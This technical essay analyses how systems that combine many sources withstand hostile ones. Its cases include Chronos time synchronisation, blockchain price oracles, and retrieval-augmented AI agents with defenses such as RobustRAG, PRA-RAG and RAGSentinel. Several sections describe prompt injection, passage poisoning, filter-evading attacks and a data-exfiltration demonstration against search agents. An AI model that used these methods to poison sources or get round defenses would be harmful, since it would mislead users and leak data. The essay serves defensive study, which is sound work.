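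The attacker could instead arrange the false readings so that trimming removes every honest one. If there are at least six honest readings, they can't all fit into one discarded group of five, so each group must contain some. The surviving readings then lie between honest ones, and their average can't be far wrong. With ten false readings, however, the attacker can supply all five survivors.

Random sampling makes that very unlikely when most of the pool is honest. If the attacker controls a seventh of 500 servers, the chance that a sample of 15 includes ten or more of them is about three in a million. Even if that happens, the comparison with the client's own clock limits how far one bad sample can move the clock, so the attacker has to succeed repeatedly. Rozen-Schiff and colleagues estimate that shifting the clock by a tenth of a second would take an attacker more than 20 years.

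### Capturing the list of servers

The 20-year estimate depends on which servers are in the pool. Chronos builds its pool through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into internet addresses. In the original design, the client looked up pool.ntp.org once an hour for 24 hours and received four server addresses each time, for a total of 96.

*Pitfalls of Provably Secure Systems in Internet The Case of Chronos-NTP* (Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner, 2020) showed that one forged DNS answer could give an attacker control of the pool. A single DNS reply can hold up to 89 addresses. The attacker can also make the client's DNS server keep the reply for more than 24 hours, so the remaining lookups return the same forged answer and add no honest servers. If the attack succeeds by the twelfth lookup, the pool holds 89 hostile servers and at most 44 honest ones, so the hostile share is at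 least slightly over the two-thirds that the attacker needs.

A random sample of 15 from this pool contains ten or more hostile servers about 60% of the time. Panic mode is no better. If all the hostile clocks run fast, discarding the lowest third of the 133 readings removes the readings from all 44 honest servers, so the client averages only false times.

An ordinary client looks up its servers once, when it starts, so an attacker gets one chance. Chronos looks up servers repeatedly to build a large and diverse pool, but this gives the attacker twelve chances and makes the pool easier to capture.

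The same three researchers' *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) blames the attack on Chronos on proving a system secure in isolation. The proof covered attackers who tampered with time readings, but Chronos also depended on DNS, which had well-known weaknesses. Signed DNS answers would have stopped the attack, but none of the 30 directory servers for pool.ntp.org supported them. Certificate authorities have had to check DNS signatures from their primary location since March 2026, though this helps only with domains whose owners sign their records.

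Jeitner and colleagues proposed accepting no more than four addresses per reply and rejecting replies with unusually long lifetimes. They acknowledged that an attacker who controlled the client's DNS for a full day would still succeed. The 2024 specification still collects servers through DNS, using about 125 lookups for 500 addresses, and its description of the process includes neither limit. It does recommend using servers from many regions and lets users add some by hand. It treats attackers who control a larger share of the servers as out of scope, partly because anyone who controlled so much of a worldwide pool could do worse things than change the time. That reasoning is a weak answer to the DNS attack, which corrupts one client's server list without requiring control of the worldwide pool.

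An attacker can also get onto the list legitimately. Volunteers run the servers behind pool.ntp.org, and *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) reports that anyone can register one with just an email address. The pool hands out servers in proportion to a weight that each owner sets, so the attacker's share of the servers may understate how often clients are sent to them.

### Thirty-one nodes and one price

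Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can't look up outside information. A lending contract that accepts a token as collateral needs the token's price, which usually comes from an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto the blockchain. If the oracle's price is too high, a borrower can take out far more than the collateral will cover.

Chainlink runs the most widely used oracle networks. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that fewer than a third of a network's nodes are faulty (n ≥ 3f + 1). Chainlink uses 31 nodes for the price of ether in dollars, so up to ten can be faulty. *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the protocol, in which a leading node gathers signed prices from at least 21 nodes and sorts them. At least 11 nodes must sign the resulting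 report before a contract on the blockchain accepts it and publishes the median. Because at most ten of the 21 or more prices are false, the median always lies between two honest ones.

Chainlink chooses the nodes in its price networks and doesn't currently let outsiders join. This keeps an attacker from flooding the vote with fake nodes, but users have to trust Chainlink to choose well.

The protocol guarantees that the published price stays within the range of honest prices, but that range can be wide. Zhai and colleagues examined 84,097 price reports from March 2021 to June 2025 and found that the range could reach 13.13% of the price of ether. In simulations based on the same feed, hostile nodes moved the published price by up to 8.47% without pushing it outside the honest range. A lender could therefore lose a lot of money even when the guarantee holds. Breidenbach and colleagues also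 acknowledge that their fault limit doesn't cover a software error that takes down the whole network at once.

### When the nodes read a bad price

On 4 November 2025, a Chainlink feed priced one wrsETH, a token that should have been worth about 1.06 ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or roughly $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that someone began exploiting the error within 30 seconds by borrowing large amounts from the lending protocol Moonwell. The borrower made about $1 million, and Moonwell was left with almost $3.7 million in bad debt. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, an analysis for the security firm Halborn, also identifies the feed's wrong price as the root cause.

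According to an analyst's thread reposted on OKX's *Trending topics*, most nodes in the vote had reported inflated prices and a minority had reported the correct one. The analyst suspected, but could not confirm, that the nodes relied on trading pools that had lost most of their funds after an attack on another exchange, Balancer. If so, nobody needed to corrupt any nodes, because honest nodes relaying a bad price were already the majority.

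A smaller loss in 2025 began with a single trade. Crowdfund Insider (2025) reports that an automated trader swapped about $210,000 for deUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, in a market with little money in it. Chainlink's feed, which weights prices by trading volume, picked up the resulting jump and published a price of $1.0283 on another blockchain. The lending platform Euler then automatically closed out $532,000 of borrowers' positions. ForkLog's *Euler User Loses $500,000 Due to Temporary deUSD Spike on Avalanche* reports that the spike lasted three minutes. A defender of Chainlink pointed out that the feed carried a "High Risk" label, but the contract using it had already acted on the price.

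The largest of these losses was caused deliberately, according to US regulators. Mango Markets, a trading platform, priced its own token, MNGO, by averaging its prices on three outside exchanges (Willkie, 2023). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Release Number 8647-23* (2023) describes a civil complaint by the agency, which alleges that a trader named Eisenberg took large positions that would gain value if MNGO rose, then rapidly bought the token on all three exchanges. The oracle's price rose more than thirteenfold in 30 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Action Against Decentralized Digital Asset Manipulation Is First of Its Kind* (2023), and Eisenberg withdrew over $110 million in October 2022.

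Replacing the average with a median wouldn't have stopped this, because the alleged purchases moved all three inputs. The exchanges reported real prices at which people were trading MNGO. Markets with few traders are easy to move for much the same reason the fictional Apollo-9 wristband was easy to promote. In both cases, the attacker had little honest activity to outweigh.

### Separate limits for nodes and sources

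*DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) counts faulty data sources separately from faulty nodes. Its oracle protocol needs only 2f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones when honest prices are close together. The protocol accepts the first group of f + 1 prices, all within a set distance of one another, to reach the blockchain. At least one of those prices comes from an honest node, so the group's average is within the set distance of an honest node's price. The blockchain puts competing groups in order, so the nodes don't have to agree on one among themselves. If no group forms, the protocol switches to 3f + 1 nodes and takes a median.

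Chakka and colleagues tested the idea on 30 days of bitcoin prices from seven exchanges, including FTX, which collapsed during that period. Bitcoin averaged about $19,600. A group formed in 93% of rounds when prices had to be within $25 of each other, and in 99% when they had to be within $53. If several nodes read the same exchange, though, close prices are weak evidence of accuracy.

Sixteen nodes that all read one exchange can tolerate five bad nodes, but if the exchange itself is bad, they all get bad data. To tolerate f bad exchanges, each node has to take the median of at least 2f + 1 exchanges. Similarly, the certificate check's five viewpoints all look at one website, and a single directory supplied all 15 servers in each Chronos sample.

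An AI system with several reader agents needs the same two limits, one for readers and one for pages. Its search engine needs separate attention because it determines which sources get a vote, as DNS does for Chronos. If three readers run the same query on the same engine, their three votes all draw on the same list of results.

Chronos also compares each new average with the client's own clock, a safeguard that doesn't depend on counting. A similar test would have caught the wrsETH price, which was more than a million times too high, but it might have missed deUSD's three-cent rise. An agent can likewise check a surprising claim against what it already knows, but it has no earlier information about a product as new as the Apollo-9.

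## Reading each source separately and combining the answers

Chronos collects a separate time from each server before averaging any of them, and a certificate authority collects a separate result from each location. A typical search agent instead puts all its pages into one prompt, and the model writes one answer from the combined text. There are then no separate answers to vote on, and no limit on how much a single page can change the answer.

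If the model answers from each page or small group of pages separately, each answer again counts as one vote, and a hostile page can affect only one vote.

### One page in a shared prompt

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage one page can do by adding a single unreliable website to real search results. It ran 300 test cases on agents built with 17 models. The website misled GPT-4.1-mini most often, in 90.5% of cases, when the agent searched only once, using the user's exact question. That figure overstates the threat from an average bad page, because the paper kept only cases in which the website had already misled a baseline agent. Reasoning models were harder to mislead, as were agents that made better use of their searches. Reminding the model that search results can be unreliable helped only a little.

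An injected instruction is the most direct way to take over a shared prompt, but a false claim about the other pages can also work. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CorruptRAG, in which a single planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest. In the supplement example, the planted page might report that the regulator has withdrawn its notice. A model that reads all ten pages together may then discount every page that mentions the recall. If the model reads each page separately, the planted page can't affect how it reads the others, and the false claim produces only one answer of "safe" among ten.

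Luo and colleagues report that agents that search repeatedly and cross-check what they find often dilute the influence of a single planted page. A short edit to a page that agents often retrieve can still reach their reports. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that agents retrieved such an edit in 57–76% of their runs on a topic and cited it in 38–51% of their reports.

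### Counting keywords

In 2024, Xiang and colleagues built RobustRAG, the first system to combine separate reading with a proof about the resulting text. It divides the passages returned by a search, normally ten, into groups of neighboring passages. The groups have a fixed size, which is one by default. RobustRAG then prompts the model separately for each group, asking it to answer from those passages or say "I don't know".

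Combining the answers is the hard part. A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer to "What is the highest mountain?", but a program comparing whole answers would count them as different. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It splits each answer at uninformative words such as "but" and "then" and keeps the words and phrases in between. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by making the model repeat it.

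RobustRAG then discards the rare keywords. It keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least min(α × a, β) answers, where a is the number of groups that gave an answer, and the designer chooses the fraction α and the whole number β. The cut-off is β when there are many answers, but drops to α × a when there are few so that the keywords from honest passages aren't all discarded. Finally, the model gets the question and the remaining keywords in alphabetical order, but none of the passages, and writes the answer the user sees.

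### Adding up probabilities

Keywords suit answers of a few words. For whole paragraphs, Xiang and colleagues combine the groups while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. RobustRAG obtains these probabilities separately for each group, leaves out groups that would almost certainly lead to "I don't know", and adds up each token's probabilities across the remaining groups.

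If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a chosen margin, η, RobustRAG writes the leading token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose with no passages. Every group then continues from the same partial answer.

A probability can't exceed one, so a hostile group can add at most one to any token's total. Suppose seven honest groups give "lead" a total of 5.6 and "mercury" a total of 0.9. One hostile page can shrink the difference from 4.7 to 3.7 but can't reverse it. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, whereas keyword counting requires only its answers.

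### From a vote margin to a certificate

The proof is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question. An attacker who inserts one page into the top ten results pushes out the lowest-ranked page, leaving nine honest pages. If six of them lead to "recalled" and three to "safe", "recalled" leads by three votes. The hostile page can reduce that lead only to two, so "recalled" still wins whatever the page contains. In general, with f hostile pages among n, the leading answer among the honest pages is certain to win if its lead is greater than f. If the honest pages all lead to the same answer, this is the familiar condition n − f > f.

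Keywords need more care because the attacker can change the final prompt without winning a vote. Suppose the question is what contaminated the supplement, with f = 1 and Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, α = 0.2 and β = 3. Two of the nine honest pages don't mention a contaminant, and the other seven produce answers. "Lead" appears in six of these answers, "capsules" in three and "cadmium" in one. If the hostile page also produces an answer, there are eight answers and the cut-off is 1.6, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept.

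- "Lead" and "capsules" are always kept. They already appear in enough honest answers, and the attacker can't remove them.
- A word that only the hostile page introduces, such as "pollen", is never kept, because it appears in one answer.
- "Cadmium" is contestable. It has one honest answer, and the attacker can choose whether to supply another.

The attacker could write infinitely many different pages, but they can lead to only two keyword lists, one with "cadmium" and one without. A certification program runs the final prompt on both lists and compares the results with the known correct answer. If both results name lead, the program certifies the question for f = 1. Each additional contestable keyword doubles the number of lists, and if there are more than 15, the program stops and records a failure.

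Xiang and colleagues' scoring accepts any answer that contains the correct one, so "lead and cadmium" would pass even if only one of them is correct. The certificate therefore protects better against losing the right answer than against gaining a wrong one, although an attacker can add only wrong keywords that already appear in an honest answer.

Keyword counting excludes made-up words only while the cut-off is greater than f. If only five of the ten pages produce answers, α × a falls to one, and "pollen" survives even if it comes from a single hostile page. Pages that produce no answer weaken keyword counting much as they weaken a vote.

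For summed probabilities, the program checks the lead at every token. A lead greater than η + f guarantees that the leading token is chosen. If the lead is between |η − f| and η + f, the attacker can switch the result between the leading token and the token the model would choose without passages, so the program follows both possibilities. A lead of η − f or less guarantees the token the model would choose without passages. The program ends the attempt at any other lead, because the attacker might then insert a token of their own. The possible answers form a branching tree, and the certified score is the score of the worst answer.

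### Where an injected instruction stops

When the model reads each group separately, an injected instruction can change only one group's answer, and each keyword in that answer counts once. The page containing the instruction never reaches the final prompt, so the instruction can't change how the model reads the other nine pages.

This protection also depends on the cut-off, because RobustRAG keeps phrases as well as single words. If the cut-off is two, two hostile pages could get a short instruction into the final prompt.

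Voting also can't undo what a model did while reading. Luo and colleagues describe a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a website made an agent with search tools retrieve confidential company data and send it to the attacker's server. One such page is enough to leak data, whatever the result of the vote. The model that reads each page should therefore have no tools and no access to private data.

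### What RobustRAG achieved

Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one hostile passage in ten, on samples of 100 questions. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, Mistral-7B with keyword counting answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% with ordinary retrieval and 8% with no passages. Xiang and colleagues certified 38% of the questions, meaning no single inserted passage could make RobustRAG get them wrong. On a multiple-choice version, where simple voting is possible, accuracy was 81% and the certified share was 71%.

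RobustRAG did much better against real attacks than its certificate guarantees. Under both prompt injection and planted false passages, Mistral-7B still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with the guaranteed 38%. An overly conservative proof may not explain the whole gap. An attacker who knew the honest answers could choose the contestable keywords that do the most harm, and these two standard attacks weren't designed to do that.

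Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. For example, prompt injection succeeded on 97% of RealtimeQA questions against an undefended Llama-2-7B. Keyword counting reduced this to 12%, and summing probabilities reduced it to 5%. The certified share shrinks as f grows and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are hostile.

Larger groups give the model more information in each prompt but leave fewer answers to combine. With Mistral-7B and summed probabilities, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy on RealtimeQA. But ten passages then form only four groups, so two hostile passages in different groups corrupt half the answers.

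Xiang and colleagues used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are far behind the models that agents use in late 2026. The proof holds for any model, but the 38% figure doesn't carry over to newer ones. A better model should find the answer in a single page more often, which would increase the honest lead. It may also resist more attacks in a shared prompt, so reading sources separately would help less.

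Newer tests give similar results on simple questions. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran RobustRAG on Mistral-7B and on two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions, attacks succeeded 3–13% of the time when one passage in ten was planted.

### Choosing the most typical subset

Tan and colleagues' PRA-RAG compares passages before the model reads any of them. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In the standard setup, PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It joins the three embeddings in each subset into one vector, then looks for the subset whose vector is at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the vectors.

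PRA-RAG then averages the three embeddings in this most typical subset, giving more weight to passages closer to the question. The model receives the average instead of the passages and answers once. If there are more than 200 subsets, PRA-RAG examines a random sample of 200.

This method requires a majority of clean subsets, which is harder to get than a majority of clean pages. With one hostile passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The standard setup therefore tolerates one hostile passage, whereas an ordinary vote among eight sources tolerates three. Tan and colleagues' main experiments stay within this limit because they make 20% of the eight passages hostile, rounded down to one.

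The theorem limits how far hostile passages can move the center, measured as an angle between embeddings. It doesn't limit how often the final answer is wrong, and the bound is loose. For Vicuna-7B on MS-MARCO, the bound averaged 1.91 radians (about 109 degrees) under PoisonedRAG, a standard attack that plants passages supporting a chosen false answer. Embeddings 90 degrees apart have zero similarity, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a shift to an unrelated result.

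To conclude that PRA-RAG picks a clean subset, Tan and colleagues must also assume that every subset containing a hostile passage lies clearly outside the cluster of clean subsets. That assumption might fail if a hostile page copied the regulator's notice and changed only the product name.

In the experiments, attacks very rarely succeeded against PRA-RAG. With Vicuna-7B on MS-MARCO, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 1% of the time and the model answered 68% of questions correctly (the abstract gives 71%). Without a defense, the attack succeeded 33% of the time and accuracy was 35%. With RobustRAG, the attack succeeded 7% of the time and accuracy was 40%.

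PRA-RAG compares less favorably with RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. With Mistral-7B, it cut attack success to 3%, against 24% for RobustRAG, but answered only 37% of questions correctly, against 56%. The newer GPT-5-mini scored 43–59% under the same attack across three datasets, about the same as the small models. This may be because GPT-5-mini accepts only text, so Llama3-8B first had to turn the averaged embedding back into text. Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG mainly for false passages, not for prompt injection.

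### Filters and attackers who know about them

Quan and colleagues' own system, RAGSentinel, also screens passages in advance. A separate text encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage, and RAGSentinel records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average change from each, finds a central point that a few outliers can't move far, and keeps the half of the passages that fit best with that point and with their neighbors. The main model then reads the remaining passages together, so a hostile passage that gets through shares a prompt with the others.

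Quan and colleagues prove that no hostile passage survives if honest passages are the majority, cluster closely enough and lie far enough from every hostile one. An agent can't check these conditions without knowing which passages are hostile. With one hostile passage in ten, attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time. At around four in ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one, even though honest passages were still the majority.

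They also tried three adaptive attacks, which were designed with knowledge of the defense. Each selected the planted passages most likely to pass a particular step of the filter. On HotpotQA, this raised attack success from 8% to as much as 11%. But the attackers had no access to the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave attacks with that access as an open problem. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so an attacker who guesses that the defender uses it can test attacks on a copy. RobustRAG's certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

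An attack mild enough to pass a filter may also do less damage. Shen and colleagues saw this when they adapted a prompt injection to get past ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check.

Other defenses treat close agreement as a warning sign. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, which isolates clusters of very similar passages and beat RobustRAG by wide margins on several models and at several proportions of hostile passages. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes another filter that removes suspicious clusters, and notes that it may miss an attack with few planted passages and may remove honest passages that happen to agree. For example, ten newspapers carrying the same agency story could look like a coordinated attack. RAGSentinel would treat the same agreement as a sign of honesty, so an attack that uses a few near-identical passages may work against one kind of filter but not the other.

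*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) divided a false claim among five passages, each about four-fifths harmless text. One passage supported the claim fairly openly, while others presented it as background or blurred the difference between the right and wrong answers. When the passages shared a prompt, retrieving five instead of two raised the attack's success rate by about eight percentage points on average.

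Pereira and colleagues didn't test separate reading. It might work well against hints that persuade only in combination, because the model never reads them together. But if each hint is enough to change one answer, the attacker gets five votes.

### Facts on different pages

Suppose the user asks who owns the factory that made the recalled supplement. The regulator's notice names the factory, and a business register names its owner. If the model reads either page alone, it has to output "I don't know".

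In Quan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, RobustRAG answered 55–57% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 71–76% for ordinary retrieval. Attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 19–40% of the time, far more often than on MS-MARCO. A likely reason is that few honest passages can answer a HotpotQA question alone, so a false answer has little competition and the keyword cut-off falls.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and running RobustRAG on each. Every step then needs its own certificate. If certificates held for 38% of questions at each of two steps, and the steps were independent, both would hold for about 14%.

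An attacker can also exploit the way early answers shape later searches. In KidnapRAG, an attack described by Luo and colleagues, some pages attract the first search, others lead the agent to rewrite its query, and the rest supply false evidence. A certificate for a fixed set of ten passages doesn't cover the steps that led the agent to retrieve them.

### Long answers and different wording

A list of keywords loses the connections between facts. Xiang and colleagues had models write short biographies, which GPT-3.5 scored from 0 to 100. Mistral-7B scored 78.4 with ordinary retrieval, 64.8 with keyword counting, and 71.2 with summed probabilities when η was one.

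Raising η to four gave the best certified score, 51.2, but Mistral-7B's biographies then scored only 63.4 without an attack, not much above the 59.4 they scored with no passages. At this setting, RobustRAG uses the model's own guess whenever the groups don't clearly agree. Because that guess ignores the passages, poisoned ones can't corrupt it and accurate ones can't improve it. Llama-2-7B gained much more from the passages at the same setting, scoring 62.4 compared with 19.6 without them.

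Keyword counts can fail even on short answers when the wording differs. "Sagarmatha" is the Nepali name for Everest, but a keyword count treats the two names as different answers. Honest answers can be split between the names, while an attacker who controls several pages can use the same name on all of them. Keywords can also match when the answers contradict each other. "The regulator recalled it" and "it is a myth that the regulator recalled it" both contain "recalled". A second model could judge which answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes would then affect the count, as they do in ReliabilityRAG.

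### A certificate for the wrong f

RobustRAG's certification program needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. An agent answering a new question has neither, so the 38% describes performance on a test set, and a user can't tell from it whether the new answer is safe.

An agent that takes a simple vote can make a weaker check itself. If the winning answer leads by more than f votes, it also leads among the honest pages, because at most f of its votes are hostile. The agent still needs a value for f that covers the whole investigation. An attacker who can add one result to every search can put up to ten pages in front of the agent over ten searches. The agent also has to recognize pages it has already read, or it will count a frequently retrieved page, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' attack, several times.

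The ten pages about the supplement give six votes for "safe" and four for "recalled". A designer who had assumed f = 1 would wrongly conclude from this two-vote lead that most honest pages say the supplement is safe.

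## Weighting sources by reliability

A simple vote gives the regulator's notice no more influence than any one of the operator's six sites. The obvious remedy is to give more reliable sources more weight. Intelligence officers grade their sources by letter, database researchers have algorithms that estimate each source's reliability, and ReliabilityRAG favors pages that rank high in search results.

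The voting threshold now applies to weight instead of the number of sources. If every honest source gives the true answer, that answer wins as long as the hostile sources hold less than half the total weight. With equal weights, this is n ≥ 2f + 1. Good weights could let the four honest recall pages outvote the operator's six, although bad weights could also let four hostile pages outvote six honest ones.

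When independent sources answer a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A single 90% source therefore outvotes five 60% sources that disagree with it. Estimating p is hard, and an attacker who can influence the estimate can change the conclusion without controlling a majority of the sources.

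### A letter for the source and a number for the report

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a grading system that NATO still uses in an updated form. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content, so a "probably true" report from a "fairly reliable" source is a C2. The US Army used these labels in the 1970s:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
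|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. A new source gets an F even if its report turns out to be right. An agent that graded web pages this way would have to give most of them an F, including all six of the operator's pages.

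The letter reflects the source's past record, and the number reflects how well the report fits everything else the officer knows. The two can differ because a reliable source may pass on a false rumor and an unreliable one may be the first to hear the truth. Grading them separately also prevents the source's record from being counted twice. If an officer raises the number because the source has an A, someone reading the code can't tell that the record was counted in both grades.

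The number scale has an obvious weakness. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) opens with questions that include what happens when a few sources confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable item. The operator's six sites do this. An officer who didn't know that one party ran them all might give 1, the best number on the scale, to each site and grade it F1.

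### How officers use the grades

Officers rarely assign the two grades independently. Samet describes an Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968, in which the letter and the number matched in 87% of the ratings (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74%, so the scale could do little to separate good reports from bad ones. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is the safe choice for the grader because it is positive without sounding overconfident.

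In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which the school had correct answers. Their grades differed from the school's on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. A flow diagram that led them through the decision didn't help.

Samet tested how 37 Army captains finishing an intelligence course read the grades. In one task, each captain learned that the enemy would attack one of two camps and saw one report for each camp. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the task two weeks later. When they estimated the probability that a report was true, a drop of one level in the number changed their estimates about as much as a drop of two levels in the letter.

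Only ten of the 37 treated the scales as independent, as the field manual required. The others assumed that a report from a source rated C would most likely be rated 3. When asked directly, 24 said they couldn't truly make the two judgments independently.

The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. On average they gave a report from a "usually reliable" (B) source a 73% chance of being true, but their answers ranged from 55% to 90%. By the formula for the best weight, a captain who answered 90% should give a B source about eleven times as much weight as one who answered 55%. Each captain's answers were fairly stable, so two captains could each be consistent and still draw opposite conclusions from the same file.

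Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants rated combinations of letters and numbers, and later rated many of them again. An earlier, smaller study had found that people were less consistent when the grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring method had produced this result, because it penalized middling ratings more than extreme ones. With a different method, participants were most consistent on mildly mismatched codes such as A3, and the analysts were least consistent on matching ones. Their remaining tests of this question were inconclusive, so I would treat it as open.

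The analysts and the public read the grades in much the same way, which suggests that training in the system has little effect on how people interpret it. Both groups gave more weight to the letter when asked how trustworthy a piece of information was, but mostly weighted the two grades about equally when asked whether they would use it. A small change in the question therefore changed how much a source's reputation counted. A language model that an agent asks to grade pages might also be sensitive to wording, and a designer could test this by phrasing the question in several ways.

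Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true. This would remove the ambiguity of "usually reliable", but it would hide whether the confidence came from the source's record or from other reports. Irwin and Mandel argue that current methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and prefer flexible guidelines that depend on the context.

### Trust that comes from agreement

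Grading sources by hand is too slow for millions of web pages. Truth discovery, a field of database research, develops algorithms that estimate sources' reliability from their claims. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) contrasts this approach with voting and averaging, which treat all sources equally. Truth discovery gives more weight to sources that are usually right. Because nobody knows in advance which claims are right, the algorithms estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of the claims together.

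Yin and colleagues proposed one of the best-known algorithms, TruthFinder, in 2008. The version below comes from Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, who compared it with eleven others. Every source starts with a trust, T, of 0.8. Each round then has two steps:

1. For each claim, add up −ln(1 − T) over the sources that make it. Call the total S. The confidence in the claim is C = 1/(1 + e^(−γS)).
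2. Set each source's trust to the average confidence of its claims.

If sources err independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is the product of their values of 1 − T, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The damping factor γ, which Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille set to 0.1, reduces the sum's effect because real sources are not independent. The full algorithm also lets similar claims support each other, which doesn't matter here because "safe" and "recalled" are opposites.

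Suppose each of the ten recall pages makes only one claim. "Safe" has six supporters, each adding −ln(0.2) = 1.61, so S = 9.66 and C = 0.72. "Recalled" has four, so S = 6.44 and C = 0.66. The C of each claim becomes the trust of the pages that made it for the next round, so the operator's pages now have higher trust than the honest ones, only because there are more of them. If three of the operator's pages then contradict three honest ones on another question, such as whether the capsules contain lead, the operator's answer wins there too.

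### Six pages against eight

TruthFinder can also let a hostile minority win. Suppose the agent finds four more honest pages, so that eight report the recall and six deny it. A simple vote now gives the right answer. Every page also makes nine other claims. The operator's pages all copy the same nine true facts from the product's label, such as the number of capsules in a bottle. The honest pages are original reporting, so each contains nine details that no other page mentions.

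In the first round, "recalled" leads by 0.784 to 0.724. Each fact from the label has six supporters, so it also gets 0.724, and the operator's average is the same. Each detail on an honest page has one supporter and gets 0.540. The average for an honest page is (0.784 + 9 × 0.540)/10, or 0.565.

In the second round, each operator page contributes −ln(1 − 0.724) = 1.29 to "safe", for a total of 7.73. Each honest page contributes only 0.83 to "recalled", and eight of them add up to 6.65. "Safe" takes the lead:

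| Round | Confidence in "recalled" | Confidence in "safe" | Trust in an honest page | Trust in an operator page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.724 | 0.565 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.684 | 0.535 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.532 | 0.666 |

Further rounds narrow the gap but don't close it, and the values settle at about 0.647 for "recalled" and 0.654 for "safe". TruthFinder has measured how often a page's claims appear elsewhere, so a site that copies labels scores higher than a reporter with a new story.

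More pages make the attack stronger. If the operator runs ten or more, the formulas keep raising their trust toward 1, and after enough rounds these pages can outvote any number of honest pages of this kind. The threshold is 1/γ, so lowering γ to 0.05 would raise it to twenty.

Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille give a small example in which TruthFinder fails without an attacker. Four sources list where four computer scientists work, and only one source is right about all four. TruthFinder gives the sources the same trust to four decimal places and gets one scientist's workplace right. An algorithm that also looks for copying between sources gets three right. None of the twelve algorithms they tested was consistently the most accurate.

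### Starting values and fixed anchors

Starting the honest pages with more trust protects TruthFinder only briefly, because its formulas recalculate trust from scratch each round. In the example of eight pages against six, if the honest pages start at 0.99 and the operator's at 0.5, "recalled" leads for three rounds, but "safe" overtakes it in the fourth. Similarly, Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille found that changing the starting trust from 0 to 0.99 made no significant difference to accuracy on a dataset about books.

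Holding trust fixed works much better. If the regulator's page keeps a trust of 0.99 in every round, "recalled" settles at about 0.73 and "safe" stays at 0.65. Fixing one page's trust also corrects the result in the original case of four against six, with 0.69 for "recalled", as long as each page makes only the one claim. Similarly, when most of the data is false, a few checked items can be used to pick the right answer from a list.

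Shen and colleagues mention an older web search system that applies a similar idea to links. It starts with a small set of pages that people have vetted, spreads trust outward along links, and demotes sites far from the vetted set. They also describe RA-RAG, which brings truth discovery to language models by repeatedly estimating each source's reliability and then taking a vote weighted by those estimates. They point out that nobody has shown that RA-RAG withstands attacks, and the example of the copied labels gives a reason to worry that it may not.

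An attacker who can't outnumber the honest pages may instead try to get a false sentence onto an anchored page, or persuade the designer to anchor the wrong site. But a designer can watch a dozen anchors closely, which is impossible for the whole web.

### The largest set without a contradiction

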